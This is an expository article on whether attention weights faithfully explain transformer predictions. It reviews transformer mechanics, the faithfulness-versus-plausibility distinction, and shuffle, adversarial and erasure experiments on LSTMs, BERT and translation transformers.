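# Faithfulness tests for attention weights in multi-head transformers

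## What are attention weights, and what would it mean for them to explain a prediction?

Attention weights are numbers that a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, computes as it processes a text. Each weight sets how heavily the model counts one word when it updates its representation of another. The weights are never negative, they come in sets that add up to 1, and anyone who can run the model can display them as a shaded grid, with darker cells for larger weights. Many people read this grid as an explanation. If a classifier labels a film review negative and the darkest cell is for "dull", they conclude that the word "dull" caused the negative label.

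Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether that conclusion is sound. The experiments that started the argument used models with a single set of weights over the input. A transformer has hundreds or thousands of sets, some computed in parallel and some depending on earlier ones, which changes what a weight means and how it can be tested.

### From text to prediction

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for translation. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In the paper's base model, each vector has 512 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between vectors, and a feed-forward part, which processes each vector separately.

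Each part computes something and adds it to the vector it receives, so a token's vector at any depth is its original embedding plus everything the layers below have added, apart from some rescaling. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A token's own information can travel up the stream without passing through attention, and no attention weight records that route. After the last layer, the model multiplies a final vector by one more matrix to get a score for each possible answer (every next token for a language model, every label for a classifier), then converts the scores into probabilities.

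The attention weights come from a comparison between vectors. Take the token at position i, which the layer is about to update. One learned matrix turns its vector into a query, q_i. Two others turn the vector of every token j that the model may draw on into a key, k_j, and a value, v_j. The model takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the key's length, which keeps the scores from growing too large for training to work well. A function called softmax then turns the scores s_ij into weights:

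α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_n exp(s_in)

Suppose three tokens have scores of about 1.1, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are roughly 3, 1 and 1, and dividing by the total of 5 gives weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Softmax never returns an exact zero, so every available token gets some weight, however irrelevant. The weights always sum to 1, so one token's weight can rise only if another's falls.

Which tokens a token can draw on depends on the model. In GPT-style language models, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. *BERT* (2018) introduced a text-encoding model, since used in much interpretability research, in which every token can draw on the whole input.

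The mechanism described so far is a single attention head. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own smaller query, key and value matrices, because a single head has to average together the information it takes from different positions. Each head worked with vectors of 64 numbers instead of 512, which kept the total computation close to that of one full-sized head.

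### The layer's output is a sum over heads and tokens

The usual description of how the heads combine hides a simple structure. In the original account, the model joins the heads' results end to end into one long vector and multiplies it by an output matrix W_O. But one can cut W_O into blocks, one for each head. Multiplying the long vector by the whole matrix gives the same answer as multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding up. Elhage and colleagues make this point, as do Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, who write the attention output at position i as

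o_i = Σ_h Σ_j α_ij^h x_j W_V^h W_O^h

Here h runs over the heads, j over the tokens, and x_j is the vector of token j as it enters the layer. The product x_j W_V^h W_O^h is the projected value: the vector head h would add to the layer output if it gave token j a weight of 1. (Some models also add a constant to every value. Since a head's weights sum to 1, that constant comes through in full whatever the weights are, and the formula omits it.)

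The whole calculation fits in a small example with one query position, three tokens (a, b and c), two heads, and two-dimensional vectors.

| Head | Token | Attention weight | Projected value | Weight × projected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.6 | (2, 0) | (1.2, 0) |
| 1 | b | 0.2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | c | 0.2 | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| 2 | a | 0.2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | b | 0.6 | (0, 2) | (0, 1.2) |
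| 2 | c | 0.2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) |

Head 1 adds (1.4, 0) and head 2 adds (0, 1.4), so the layer's attention output is their sum, (1.4, 1.4). In a real model the vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

Each head has its own softmax, so the weights sum to 1 within a head and have no common scale across heads. A weight of 0.6 is a share of that head's output, which may be a long vector in one head and close to zero in another. Researchers often average the heads' weights into a single map, which assumes that all heads matter equally.

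*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) points out that reading the weights alone assumes that a token with a larger weight contributes more to the output. This isn't necessarily true, because each weight multiplies a vector that may be long or short. In the small example, head 1 gives b and c the same weight of 0.2, yet c adds something and b adds nothing. Attention sinks are an extreme case in trained models, where they receive a large share of a head's weight but add little. Elhage and colleagues make a similar distinction between a head's matrices. Queries and keys determine which token the head takes information from, which is all an attention map shows, while the value and output matrices determine what it takes and where that information goes.

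### What the tokens on the grid stand for

The x_j in the formula is a word's original embedding only in the first layer. From the second layer on, attention has already mixed in information from other words, even though the vector is still labeled "dull" on the grid's axis.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much BERT-base mixes information across positions. For each position, they computed how strongly the vector responds to small changes in each input word, and expressed each response as a share of the total. The median share of the word originally at that position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the first three layers, the original word was the largest contributor at every position. In the last two layers, another word contributed more at 30% of positions.

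These shares are rough because they come from gradients, which capture only the response to very small changes. However, Brunner and colleagues also recovered the original word from 93% of last-layer vectors, using a simple linear map followed by a search for the nearest match among the sentence's input words. So the label on a deep attention map isn't arbitrary, but it shows only which word a vector started from, not what the vector now contains.

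### How many maps a model has

An attention map is the set of all the weights of one head on one input. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 maps for every input. On a passage of 128 tokens, each map is a 128 by 128 grid, and the model computes about 2.4 million weights in all. The word *dull* has a separate weight for each head, in each layer, for each token that the layer updates, so no single number is "the attention on *dull*". Anyone who shows a single heat map has chosen a head or a layer, or averaged, and that choice is part of the explanation.

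Larger models have far more attention maps. Among the architectures listed in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 (80 layers of 64 heads) and Mistral-Large has 8,448 (88 layers of 96 heads).

The sum over heads and tokens describes some of the newest models less well. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a large open-weight model, lists 93 layers, of which 69 use a form of linear attention. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), those layers carry a running state of fixed size, so they have no softmax map. The other 24 layers, with 96 heads each, still produce 2,304 maps, but a gate scales the attention output in these layers, so the effect of a weight also depends on the gate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that compresses keys and values along the sequence before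 attending to them, so many of its weights apply to a stretch of text rather than a single token. The sum is still the right starting point for BERT, Llama and the many models built like them, which most of the evidence concerns.

The maps in different layers also depend on one another, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Elhage and colleagues studied small models consisting only of attention layers and found heads they named induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Its map is informative because the weight lands on the token that the model then predicts. But the head can find that position only because a head in the layer below has already added information about the preceding token to each token's vector. The lower head's map, viewed alone, shows only that it consistently attends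 to the previous position, so a reader could easily miss its part in the prediction.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers were using attention weights to explain neural networks before the transformer existed. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), cites examples from as early as 2015. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and printed maps in which heads seemed to follow the structure of sentences. Later work found more such heads, including some in BERT that connect a verb to its object, such as "baked" to "cake", as Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. These patterns look right to a reader who knows grammar, but that doesn't show that they are the reason for a given prediction.

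Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms for the difference. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. An explanation can have either without the other, and they argue that the dangerous kind is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that seems sensible, and wrongly takes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

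Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that shows why asking users doesn't test faithfulness. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People using it would do better at their task because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations, which accompany the correct answers. Yet by design, the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement of an explanation's quality as evidence of faithfulness. If an attention map picks out the same words a person would have picked, that shows only that the map is plausible.

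They think faithfulness should be a matter of degree, not yes or no. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will misdescribe the model on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. They would rather know how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. That seems the right standard for attention weights too, though reaching a verdict takes longer than it would if a single counterexample were enough.

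### Three claims about a weight

Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the field has no agreed account of what a model's "reasoning process" is. People can therefore mean different things when they say that attention weights explain a prediction. They make at least three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is descriptive: the weight describes one step of the computation. For an ordinary softmax head this is true by construction, since the weight is the coefficient in the sum. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a one-layer, attention-only model is run once to record its attention maps, then run again with those maps held fixed. In the second run, the scores for the next token are a linear function of the input tokens, and the maps supply part of the coefficients. Everyone in the dispute can accept this. But the descriptive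 claim covers only one head in one layer, and the vectors being weighted may already mix information from several tokens, so the claim doesn't extend to the model's prediction.

A ranking claim goes further: tokens with larger weights had larger effects on the prediction. Most readers interpret a heat-map this way. Checking the claim requires measuring the effects independently of the weights. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small transformer with 6 layers and 8 heads to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". The model was right 96% of the time. They replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared the ranking of tokens by this change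 with the ranking by attention weight.

In the first layer the two rankings agreed fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none). The average fell to 0.10 in the second layer and about −0.1 in the third and fourth, then recovered only to 0.29 in the last. Results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.5 from the second layer up, so the weights ranked tokens well in some sentences and nearly backwards in others. We would expect this if mixing gradually makes each vector less representative of the token it is labelled with. However, the result comes from one small model on one task, and Abnar and Zuidema averaged the weights over all heads, so a single head could still have ranked the tokens well throughout.

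The counterfactual claim is that the prediction would have been different had the weight been different. According to Kadem and Zheng, displaying attention mostly gives a factual explanation (what the model attended to), while removing a head gives a counterfactual one (what would have happened without that head). Only an intervention on the model can test the counterfactual claim, and the claim may be false even for a token that matters a great deal. Changing one weight narrows only one of the many routes by which a word's information travels, whereas deleting the word from the input removes it from every head, every layer and the residual stream.

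The counterfactual can also be tested in several ways. A head's weights must sum to 1, so lowering the weight on "dull" means raising the weight on other tokens, and the result may depend on which ones. In a model with many heads, researchers must also choose whether to change the weight in one head, in a whole layer or throughout the model. These experiments may give different answers.

According to a survey by Bibal and colleagues, the early experiments in the dispute addressed the ranking and counterfactual claims together. Some compared attention weights with other measures of a token's importance, and others rearranged the weights to see whether the output changed. Bibal and colleagues found few studies in this debate that looked at attention as an explanation in models with many heads. The two they single out, on BERT and GPT-2, examined which grammatical patterns the heads follow in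 general, but not why a model made a particular prediction.

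## What did the tests built for a single attention distribution find?

The experiments that started the dispute in 2019 mostly used recurrent networks, the usual tool for processing text before transformers replaced them. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a running state as it goes. The most common version in these studies, the bidirectional LSTM, reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word, its hidden state, which reflects both the word and its surroundings. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state h_t a weight α_t and adds up the results:

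h_α = Σ_t α_t h_t

A final layer turns h_α into a prediction. Such a model has one set of attention weights per input, and everything it extracts from the text reaches the prediction through the sum h_α. If attention weights explain predictions in any model, they should do so in this kind.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, and Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently tested whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. These three papers are still the usual starting point, but *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that this work largely concerned classifiers rather than the language models now in use.

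### Comparing the weights with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace trained models to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital notes, to answer questions about a passage, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Average input length ranged from 8 tokens to about 2,200. For each input, they ranked the tokens by attention weight and compared that ranking with one based on gradients and another based on leave-one-out scores. Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each token. They held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradients, which therefore leave out a token's influence on the weights themselves. They computed leave-one-out scores by deleting each token, running the model again and recording how far the output moved.

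They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two rankings order every pair of tokens. It equals 1 if the rankings order all pairs the same way, −1 if they order all pairs in opposite ways, and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. The table gives the mean tau for some of the datasets, with a range where the two classes differed. The "averaging" model processes each word by itself, so its vectors contain no information from neighbouring words.

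| Dataset | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging model | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| CNN question answering | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The difference between the two kinds of model is the most informative part of the result. The attention layer works the same way in both, but in the LSTM each hidden state may carry information from the whole text. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the difference.

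The low LSTM figures partly reflect the choice of measure. Kendall's tau counts a pair of irrelevant words as heavily as a pair of decisive ones, and a long review has many irrelevant words whose order is close to arbitrary. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) used Pearson correlation, which depends much more on the few large values. For a similar LSTM, they found a correlation between attention and gradients of 0.80 on IMDB, but only 0.19 on a paraphrase task and 0.16 on one of the question-answering tasks. Jain and Wallace had already responded to the concern about noise from irrelevant words. They argued that it should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet on average those two agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by 0.2 or more. They did not rule out that attention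 agrees well with the other measures on the top few tokens, and the later figures suggest that it does for film reviews.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing. Later critics were less sure that the comparison tests faithfulness. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that leave-one-out is itself an explanation method, so a low correlation shows that two methods disagree without showing which is wrong. Jain and Wallace had also said they didn't regard either measure as ground truth.

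### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace's second test addresses the counterfactual claim directly. They computed the hidden states and attention weights as usual, then randomly shuffled the weights among the tokens without changing the hidden states, and recomputed the prediction. They did this 100 times for each input and took the median change in the output, measured as total variation distance (TVD). TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a classifier with two labels, it equals the size of the change in either label's probability.

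In one example, the model put a large weight on "waste" in a negative film review. It gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the median shuffle of the attention weights changed that by 0.006. Shuffling also had little effect on many inputs in many of the datasets, including some where one token had most of the weight. The clearest exception was hospital notes that the model had labelled as showing diabetes. Shuffling changed those predictions a great deal, probably because a few words in the notes reveal the diagnosis.

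Shuffling can reduce the model's accuracy even when the median change is small. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, repeated the test on similar LSTMs and reported the loss in F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. Shuffling lowered F1 by 3.9 points on AG News and 5.0 on short film reviews (the SST dataset), but by 13.4 on IMDB and 22.4 on a task about types of anaemia. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) also found much larger losses on tasks with paired texts or generated text than on tasks that classify a single text.

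Shuffling attention weights can make little difference to the output when the vectors being averaged are similar. The first head of the small example can serve as a model with one attention distribution. Its weights for a, b and c are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and its vectors are (2, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), so its output is (1.4, 0). Swapping the weights of a and b changes the output to (0.6, 0). If the vectors were instead (1.5, 0), (1.3, 0) and (1.4, 0), the first entry of the output would stay between 1.3 and 1.5 whatever the weights were, because the output is a weighted average.

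Trained LSTMs resemble the second case. Mohankumar and colleagues measured how closely the hidden states align with their average, where 1 means they all point in the same direction. The LSTMs scored between 0.43 and 0.77, against 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors. Adding a penalty for similar hidden states during training lowered the score to between 0.04 and 0.24. Accuracy changed little on most tasks, but shuffling the attention weights now changed the output substantially.

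Tutek and Šnajder reached the same explanation by analyzing the output layer. That layer is linear in these models, so the score behind a prediction is exactly the attention-weighted average of the scores that the individual hidden states would produce alone. In the AG News model, a single hidden state gave the predicted label an average probability of 0.89. Nearly any hidden state could have produced the prediction, because the recurrent layers had already spread the evidence across all of them. So when shuffling the attention weights doesn't change a prediction, the result reflects the hidden states as much as the attention. It refutes the claim that the prediction depended on those particular weights, but it can't show that the highlighted word was unimportant, since that word may have influenced every hidden state before the model applied attention.

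### Searching for different weights with the same output

Besides testing random shuffles, which sample a few alternatives, Jain and Wallace searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals for each input while leaving the output almost unchanged. They allowed the output to change by a TVD of at most 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small differences can add up over more possible answers. An optimiser adjusted several candidate sets of weights at once, with a penalty for exceeding the limit and a reward for differing from the originals and from one another.

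The tests measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). JSD compares each distribution p with the average of the two, m, by summing p × log(p/m) over the tokens, then averages the two results. Identical distributions score 0. The maximum is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, however long the text. Two distributions reach it when they put all their weight on entirely different tokens, because m is then half of p wherever p is above zero, so every ratio p/m is 2. In the small example, moving the weight of 0.6 from a to b gives a JSD of about 0.10.

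The search often reached a divergence close to the maximum. For the review above, it shifted attention from "waste" to "was" while the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace found only a weak tendency for such alternatives to be scarcer when the original attention was concentrated on one token. Notes labelled as showing diabetes were again the exception.

Jain and Wallace concluded that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights either is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought the search for alternative weights was bound to succeed, because for an average IMDB review of 179 tokens the optimiser could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output probability. It could also start afresh for every review. They also noticed that in the question-answering examples the alternative weights had often just moved to another occurrence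 of the right word. In one example, the question is "Where is Sandra?" and the passage says that both John and Sandra travelled to the garden, so "garden" appears twice.

### Erasing the most-attended tokens

Serrano and Smith used a weaker standard, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer, not whether those vectors still represent the original words. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted ratings for reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. Some models had one attention layer over all the words. Others had one over the words in each sentence and a second over the sentences, and for those they tested only the second.

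Erasing an item meant setting its weight to zero and scaling up the remaining weights to sum to 1 again. Without this rescaling, the output vector would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

The first test compared erasing the item with the largest attention weight to erasing one chosen at random. Erasing the top item nearly always had the greater effect, and where it didn't, the two weights tended to be close. But the effects were often tiny, even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4. In the recurrent models with two attention layers, erasing the top item changed the decision but erasing the random one didn't for about 8% to 12% of test documents, depending on the dataset. The reverse happened for 1% to 3%. Neither erasure changed the decision for 84% to 90%, even though these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

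Serrano and Smith then erased items one at a time, from the largest weight down, until the decision flipped. If attention ranks items well, erasing a few should be enough. The ideal benchmark is the smallest set whose removal flips the decision, but finding it would mean trying every subset, so they compared attention with other orderings. Attention usually beat a random order but often lost to an order based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model that mixed information between words or sentences before attention, the gradient order flipped the decision sooner at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

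All the orderings took many erasures to change the label. For some recurrent models with attention over words, the median document kept its label until nearly every token was erased. The number of erasures fell sharply in models that mixed information only between close neighbours, and further in models with no mixing, where attention ranked items about as well as gradients did. This matches Jain and Wallace's result for the averaging model, though the method and most of the data were different. Attention weights were a reasonable guide to importance when each vector represented one word, but a poor one when a recurrent network had spread information across the vectors.

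### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested LSTMs on Jain and Wallace's two-class tasks. They first checked whether the tasks need attention at all by training a second version of each model with every attention weight fixed to the same value. The table compares their results with those of Tutek and Šnajder, who trained models normally and made the weights uniform afterwards.

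| Dataset | F1 with learned attention | F1 when trained with uniform attention | Points lost by retraining | Points lost when Tutek and Šnajder made trained weights uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 96.4 | 96.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 94.2 | 93.4 | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| SST | 83.1 | 82.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| IMDB | 90.2 | 87.9 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| Anaemia | 93.8 | 89.9 | 3.9 | 21.6 |
| Diabetes | 77.5 | 70.6 | 6.9 | all (F1 fell to 0) |

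Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets from their later tests. But the last column suggests that this was premature. A model can learn 20 Newsgroups almost as well without attention, yet one that has learned to use attention loses about ten points when attention is removed. (The two groups' models differed slightly, so the columns aren't exactly comparable.) The retraining test shows whether a task requires attention, not whether a given trained model uses it.

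Their second test measured how much attention varies between ordinary models. They trained eight models with different random starting values and compared the attention weights. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable, so very different weights found by a search are unusual. On notes without a diabetes diagnosis, the weights already varied widely between ordinary models, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternatives for those notes less striking. The comparison provides a useful baseline for judging such alternatives, but variation between models doesn't make any one model's weights unfaithful, because two models may compute the same answer in different ways and each model's weights may correctly describe its own computation.

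For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from a trained LSTM and gave them to a much simpler classifier that processes each word separately. Arbitrary weights shouldn't help this classifier, but the LSTM's did. On IMDB it scored 86.3 with uniform weights, 88.8 with weights it learned itself and 90.5 with the LSTM's. On the diabetes dataset the scores were 40.4, 69.9 and 75.3. So the LSTM's weights identify words that are useful for the task. The test doesn't quite measure faithfulness, however, because it scores the simple classifier against the correct labels. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using such labels to judge faithfulness, since an explanation should describe a model's mistakes as accurately as its successes.

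The last test replaced Jain and Wallace's separate search for each input with a single adversary. This was a complete new model, trained on a whole dataset to match the original model's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. For each input, the training loss was the total variation distance between the two models' outputs minus λ times the divergence between their attention weights, so a larger λ puts more emphasis on making the attention different.

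This was harder than altering each input separately, but still quite possible. On IMDB, one adversary reached an average JSD of 0.62, close to the maximum, with an average TVD of 0.022 and an F1 of 90.5, as good as the original model. On SST, attention could diverge widely with almost no effect on predictions. On diabetes, raising the JSD to 0.65 lowered F1 from about 78 to 69. Wiegreffe and Pinter judged that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated, but they accepted that adversaries exist and that this should make anyone looking for the one true explanation in a heat map cautious.

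They also gave the adversaries' weights to the simple classifier. Its score fell to 70.0 on IMDB and 59.2 on SST, well below its scores with uniform weights, though on anaemia the adversary's weights worked as well as the original's. The adversaries had mostly learned to predict well despite their attention, presumably because the LSTM moved the evidence to the positions that received weight. Tutek and Šnajder repeated the experiment and found it hard to interpret. Training an adversary to copy the original's mistakes may push it towards the same patterns in the data, and a high JSD doesn't show whether the new weights are a reasonable alternative or nonsense.

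### Are altered weights a fair test?

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection to shuffling attention weights or searching for adversarial ones is that the model computes its weights from the hidden states, using a component trained jointly with the rest of the model. The model would not produce the weights substituted after training, so they can't count as its alternative explanation. Jain and Wallace conceded that their adversarial weights might be unlikely under the trained attention layer. According to Bibal and colleagues, Ju and colleagues went further and argued that manipulating the weights is meaningless because the resulting model no longer counts as a trained model.

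The objection succeeds against one of Jain and Wallace's inferences. They treated the weights on "was" as just as good an explanation as the weights on "waste", but the model produced the weights on "waste" and, as far as anyone knows, would never produce the others. A set of weights can explain an output even if different weights could have led to the same output.

The objection that shuffled weights are unnatural doesn't invalidate the measurement itself. Testing whether an output depends on something requires changing that thing while holding the rest fixed, which often produces a state that wouldn't arise naturally. If the prediction stays the same across 100 shuffles of the weights, then given those hidden states it didn't depend on which token had which weight. Ju and colleagues' stronger version of the objection would rule out nearly every experiment on a trained network, including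 the erasures that Serrano and Smith took care to keep realistic.

The risk of an unnatural state is greater when the output does change, because the change might come from the next layer receiving an unusual input rather than from the loss of a particular token. This risk was modest in the 2019 models, where only one simple layer followed attention, but it grows with depth. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions on a network's internal vectors often push them outside their normal range. Some of these shifts are harmless because later layers ignore them, while others activate pathways that are normally inactive. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) found the harmful kind in at most 0.8% of successful interventions on GPT-2 and Pythia, but in Qwen2.5-7B about 30% of one method's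 successes on one task depended on abnormal activity in later layers. Those experiments didn't alter attention weights, but the same concern applies to altering them in the middle of a deep model.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace much of the disagreement to unstated assumptions. Jain and Wallace's argument assumes that a model reasons similarly whenever it gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so one output shouldn't have two explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary depends more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Neither assumption is safe, since two completely random processes would agree half the time on a task with two labels, as Ju and colleagues observe.

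### What the tests take for granted

All of these procedures depend on features of the 2019 models that multi-head transformers lack.

The tests assume one attention distribution. Kendall's tau is used to correlate a single attention ranking of the tokens with gradients, and the JSD compares one set of weights with one other. A transformer computes many distributions for each input, so it has no single ranking to use. Shuffling the weights is also ambiguous, because the same reordering could apply to every head or each head could have its own. The JSD's ceiling of 0.69 holds for each distribution separately, and the original test doesn't specify how to combine thousands of them.

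These tests also rely on a single set of encoder states computed before attention, so Jain and Wallace could change the weights without changing the hidden states. In a transformer, changing the weights in any layer but the last also changes the vectors and attention maps in the layers above. Even within a layer, no single vector represents a token as h_t does, because each head has its own projected value for it. Serrano and Smith erased a hidden state by setting one weight to zero, which in a transformer would remove the token from only one head.

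The position of attention in the model also matters. In the recurrent classifiers, attention was the second-to-last step and all information passed through it, so Tutek and Šnajder could split a prediction exactly into one score per token. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses attention and later layers transform whatever attention adds, so a weight in the third of twelve layers has no fixed share of the final score. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer, even in their two-layer models, and warned that lower layers and multi-headed attention might behave differently.

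Finally, the tests assume that the model picks a label from a short list. Serrano and Smith could count the erasures needed to flip the decision because a flip is informative when there are only five or ten classes. They noted that in language modelling or translation almost any change might alter the top choice, so a flip would be too crude a signal. Also, a classifier makes one prediction for the whole text, while a model that writes a paragraph makes a new prediction, with new attention weights, for every token. The 2019 tests give no rule for which of these predictions a heat map should explain.

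## Does a transformer's prediction change when its attention weights are changed?

Changing a transformer's attention weights usually changes its prediction, but the size of the change depends on what replaces the weights and on whether any part of the system can adjust to the replacement. Randomly shuffling the weights in BERT or in a translation transformer seriously harms its predictions. Replacing each head's attention map with its average over many texts, and using that same map for every input, often does surprisingly little harm. Averaging removes only the way a head's weights vary with the input, while shuffling also disrupts the head's typical pattern.

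### One text, two texts and translation

Most of the 2019 experiments used classifiers that read a single text. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth and colleagues ran the shuffle and uniform-weight tests on recurrent models for a wider range of tasks. These included judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), answering questions about a passage (CNN and bAbI) and translating image captions from English to German (Multi30k). The table shows by how many points each change lowered the score, which is accuracy for every task except translation, where it is BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

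| Dataset | Normal score | Uniform weights from the start of training | Uniform weights imposed after training | Weights shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (one text) | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| IMDB (one text) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp (one text) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI (two texts) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN (two texts) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
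| bAbI, one supporting fact (two texts) | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

On SNLI, accuracy fell to about 34%, which is no better than guessing among three labels. This happened because the model predicts from a weighted average over the words of the first sentence, and the second sentence affects that average only through the weights. With the weights fixed, the classifier has no information about the second sentence. The drop therefore shows that the prediction depends on the weights, but it would have happened whether or not the weights were highest on words that a person would find relevant.

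Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that attention over a single text is a gate. In a neural network, a gate is a number that scales a vector and is computed from that vector. A standard gating layer multiplies f(X) by σ(g(X)), where σ squashes the gate's score into a range from 0 to 1. The attention layer of the single-text classifiers has the same form, except that softmax replaces σ. Here f leaves the hidden states unchanged and g(h) = cᵀ tanh(Wh + b), where W, b and c are constants learned in training. In a sentence-pair model the weights also depend on the other sentence, and in translation they depend on the decoder's current state, so attention does not reduce to a gate in either case. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that single-text weights "do not reflect the reasoning behind the model's prediction".

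The algebra is right, but that conclusion doesn't follow from it. A gate that passes one word and blocks the rest determines the output as much as any attention mechanism does. The argument also applies equally to every single-text classifier, yet shuffling lowered the score by 0.9 points on AG News and 7.8 on Yelp, and it greatly changed Jain and Wallace's diabetes predictions. Differences in how widely the recurrent layers spread the evidence explain this variation better.

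Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to each prediction. With the original weights, the annotators said yes for 84% of IMDB reviews and 98.5% of bAbI questions. After the weights were shuffled, the models were still right on 84% of the reviews but only 24% of the questions. Only the bAbI model depended on its original weights, even though the most heavily weighted words seemed relevant on both tasks.

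### Shuffling the weights in a transformer

In the same paper, Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled attention weights in multi-head models. They fine-tuned BERT on a single-text task and a paired-text task, and trained the original base transformer to translate. They then shuffled the attention weights, adding one layer at a time, and plotted the score at each step. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including single-text classification, where shuffling had barely lowered the scores of recurrent models.

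They attribute this to the failure of the gate argument in transformers, where each attention weight depends on both the token being updated and the token being drawn on. Depth probably matters too, because each shuffled layer passes altered vectors to the next, where another shuffle alters them further.

The translation model has attention in three places: within the encoder that reads the source sentence, within the decoder that writes the translation, and from the decoder to the encoder. Shuffling the weights did the most harm in the first decoder layer and in the attention from decoder to encoder. Vashishth and colleagues explain that shuffling there almost stops the flow of information from the source sentence. Among their recurrent models, the largest losses also came from those that needed the weights to combine information from two texts.

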